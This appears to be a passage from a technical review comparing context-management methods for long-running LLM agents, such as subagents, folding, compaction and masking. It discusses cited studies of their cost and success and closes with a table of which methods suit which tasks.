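An agent that resets its context between sub-tasks is equivalent to a split agent as far as context pollution is concerned. Given the same text, the same model assigns the same probabilities to its next step, whether it is running as a planner or as a single agent that has just cleared its history. In Anchan and Sen's crossover model, the resetting agent also incurs the same handoff tax as the split agent.

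Most single-agent methods, however, do not start the work in a clean context. A folding agent begins each branch with the whole main thread in its context, like a fork in Claude Code, so the branch inherits any mistaken assumption in the plan. An executor starts with only its sub-task. The difference should matter little when the main thread holds 8,000 tokens, as it did after FoldGRPO training, and more when planning has been long and confused.

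Isolation and compaction also differ in when the model chooses what to keep. A planner writes "install the package and report any special settings" before there are any logs, so the executor starts with instructions on what to report. A model that compacts its context has to choose what to keep after the clutter has built up, while reading all of it. But if the planner's request doesn't mention settings, the executor may leave them out, whereas a model summarising afterwards has at least read about the permission error and may recognise its importance. Neither arrangement keeps the planner's own context short forever, and HyMem did much better when it also rewrote its planner's history.

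A single agent can choose sensible points at which to compact its own context if the model is good enough. Busch and colleagues gave seven recent models a compaction tool and one paragraph of advice, then had them work through sessions of 101 to 115 turns with many separate programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 compacted three or four times per session, always at the end of a task, and never held more than 80,000 tokens in context. It matched Claude Code's success and cost 34% less than Claude Code with a 200,000-token window. Two of the other models never compacted, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote such long summaries that it cost 16% more than it did in Codex.

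The control runs in that study may be its most important result for context pollution. Agents without the tools for managing context did about as well as agents with them, even though their contexts grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens. On the hardest steps, GPT-6 Astra passed 76 of 80 with everything left in its context and 71 of 80 when it managed the context itself. With three sessions per model, such differences may be chance. But if old material had seriously impaired these models, the unmanaged runs should have been clearly worse.

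The savings from rewriting a context depend on the provider's prices, because rewriting gives up the discount on cached text. Cached text cost a tenth of the normal price for Astra and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1. Similar behaviour therefore cut costs by around half for Astra and by almost nothing for Fable.

### Which tasks suit which method

The right amount of cleaning depends on the model as well as the task. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes managers that learned to edit the contexts of four agents on BrowseComp-Plus. The managers kept more text for the stronger agents, from an average of 1,900 tokens for DeepSeek to 7,000 for GLM. Summarising by a fixed rule made the GLM agent worse.

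| Kind of task | Method the results favour | Comparison nobody has made |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair, with progress saved in files | Masking, with summaries only for very long runs | Masking against fresh executors |
| Research in many steps, each with a short answer | Folding | Folding against executors that start without the planner's history |
| Filtering large tables or catalogues | Scripts that return only the result | Scripts against executors that read the data |
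| Recalling details from hundreds of tasks earlier | History by reference | History by reference against masking or compaction alone |

None of these studies compares fresh executors with masking or compaction at equal cost. Anthropic's framework in *LOCA-bench* combined subagents with compaction, and the StuLife comparison was between subagents and a method that has the same number of roles but passes information differently. Sun and colleagues came close to the experiment that would settle whether it matters that the executor starts with a clean context. If each branch started without the main thread in its context, their folding agent would become a planner with fresh executors, and the model, tools and budget would stay the same.
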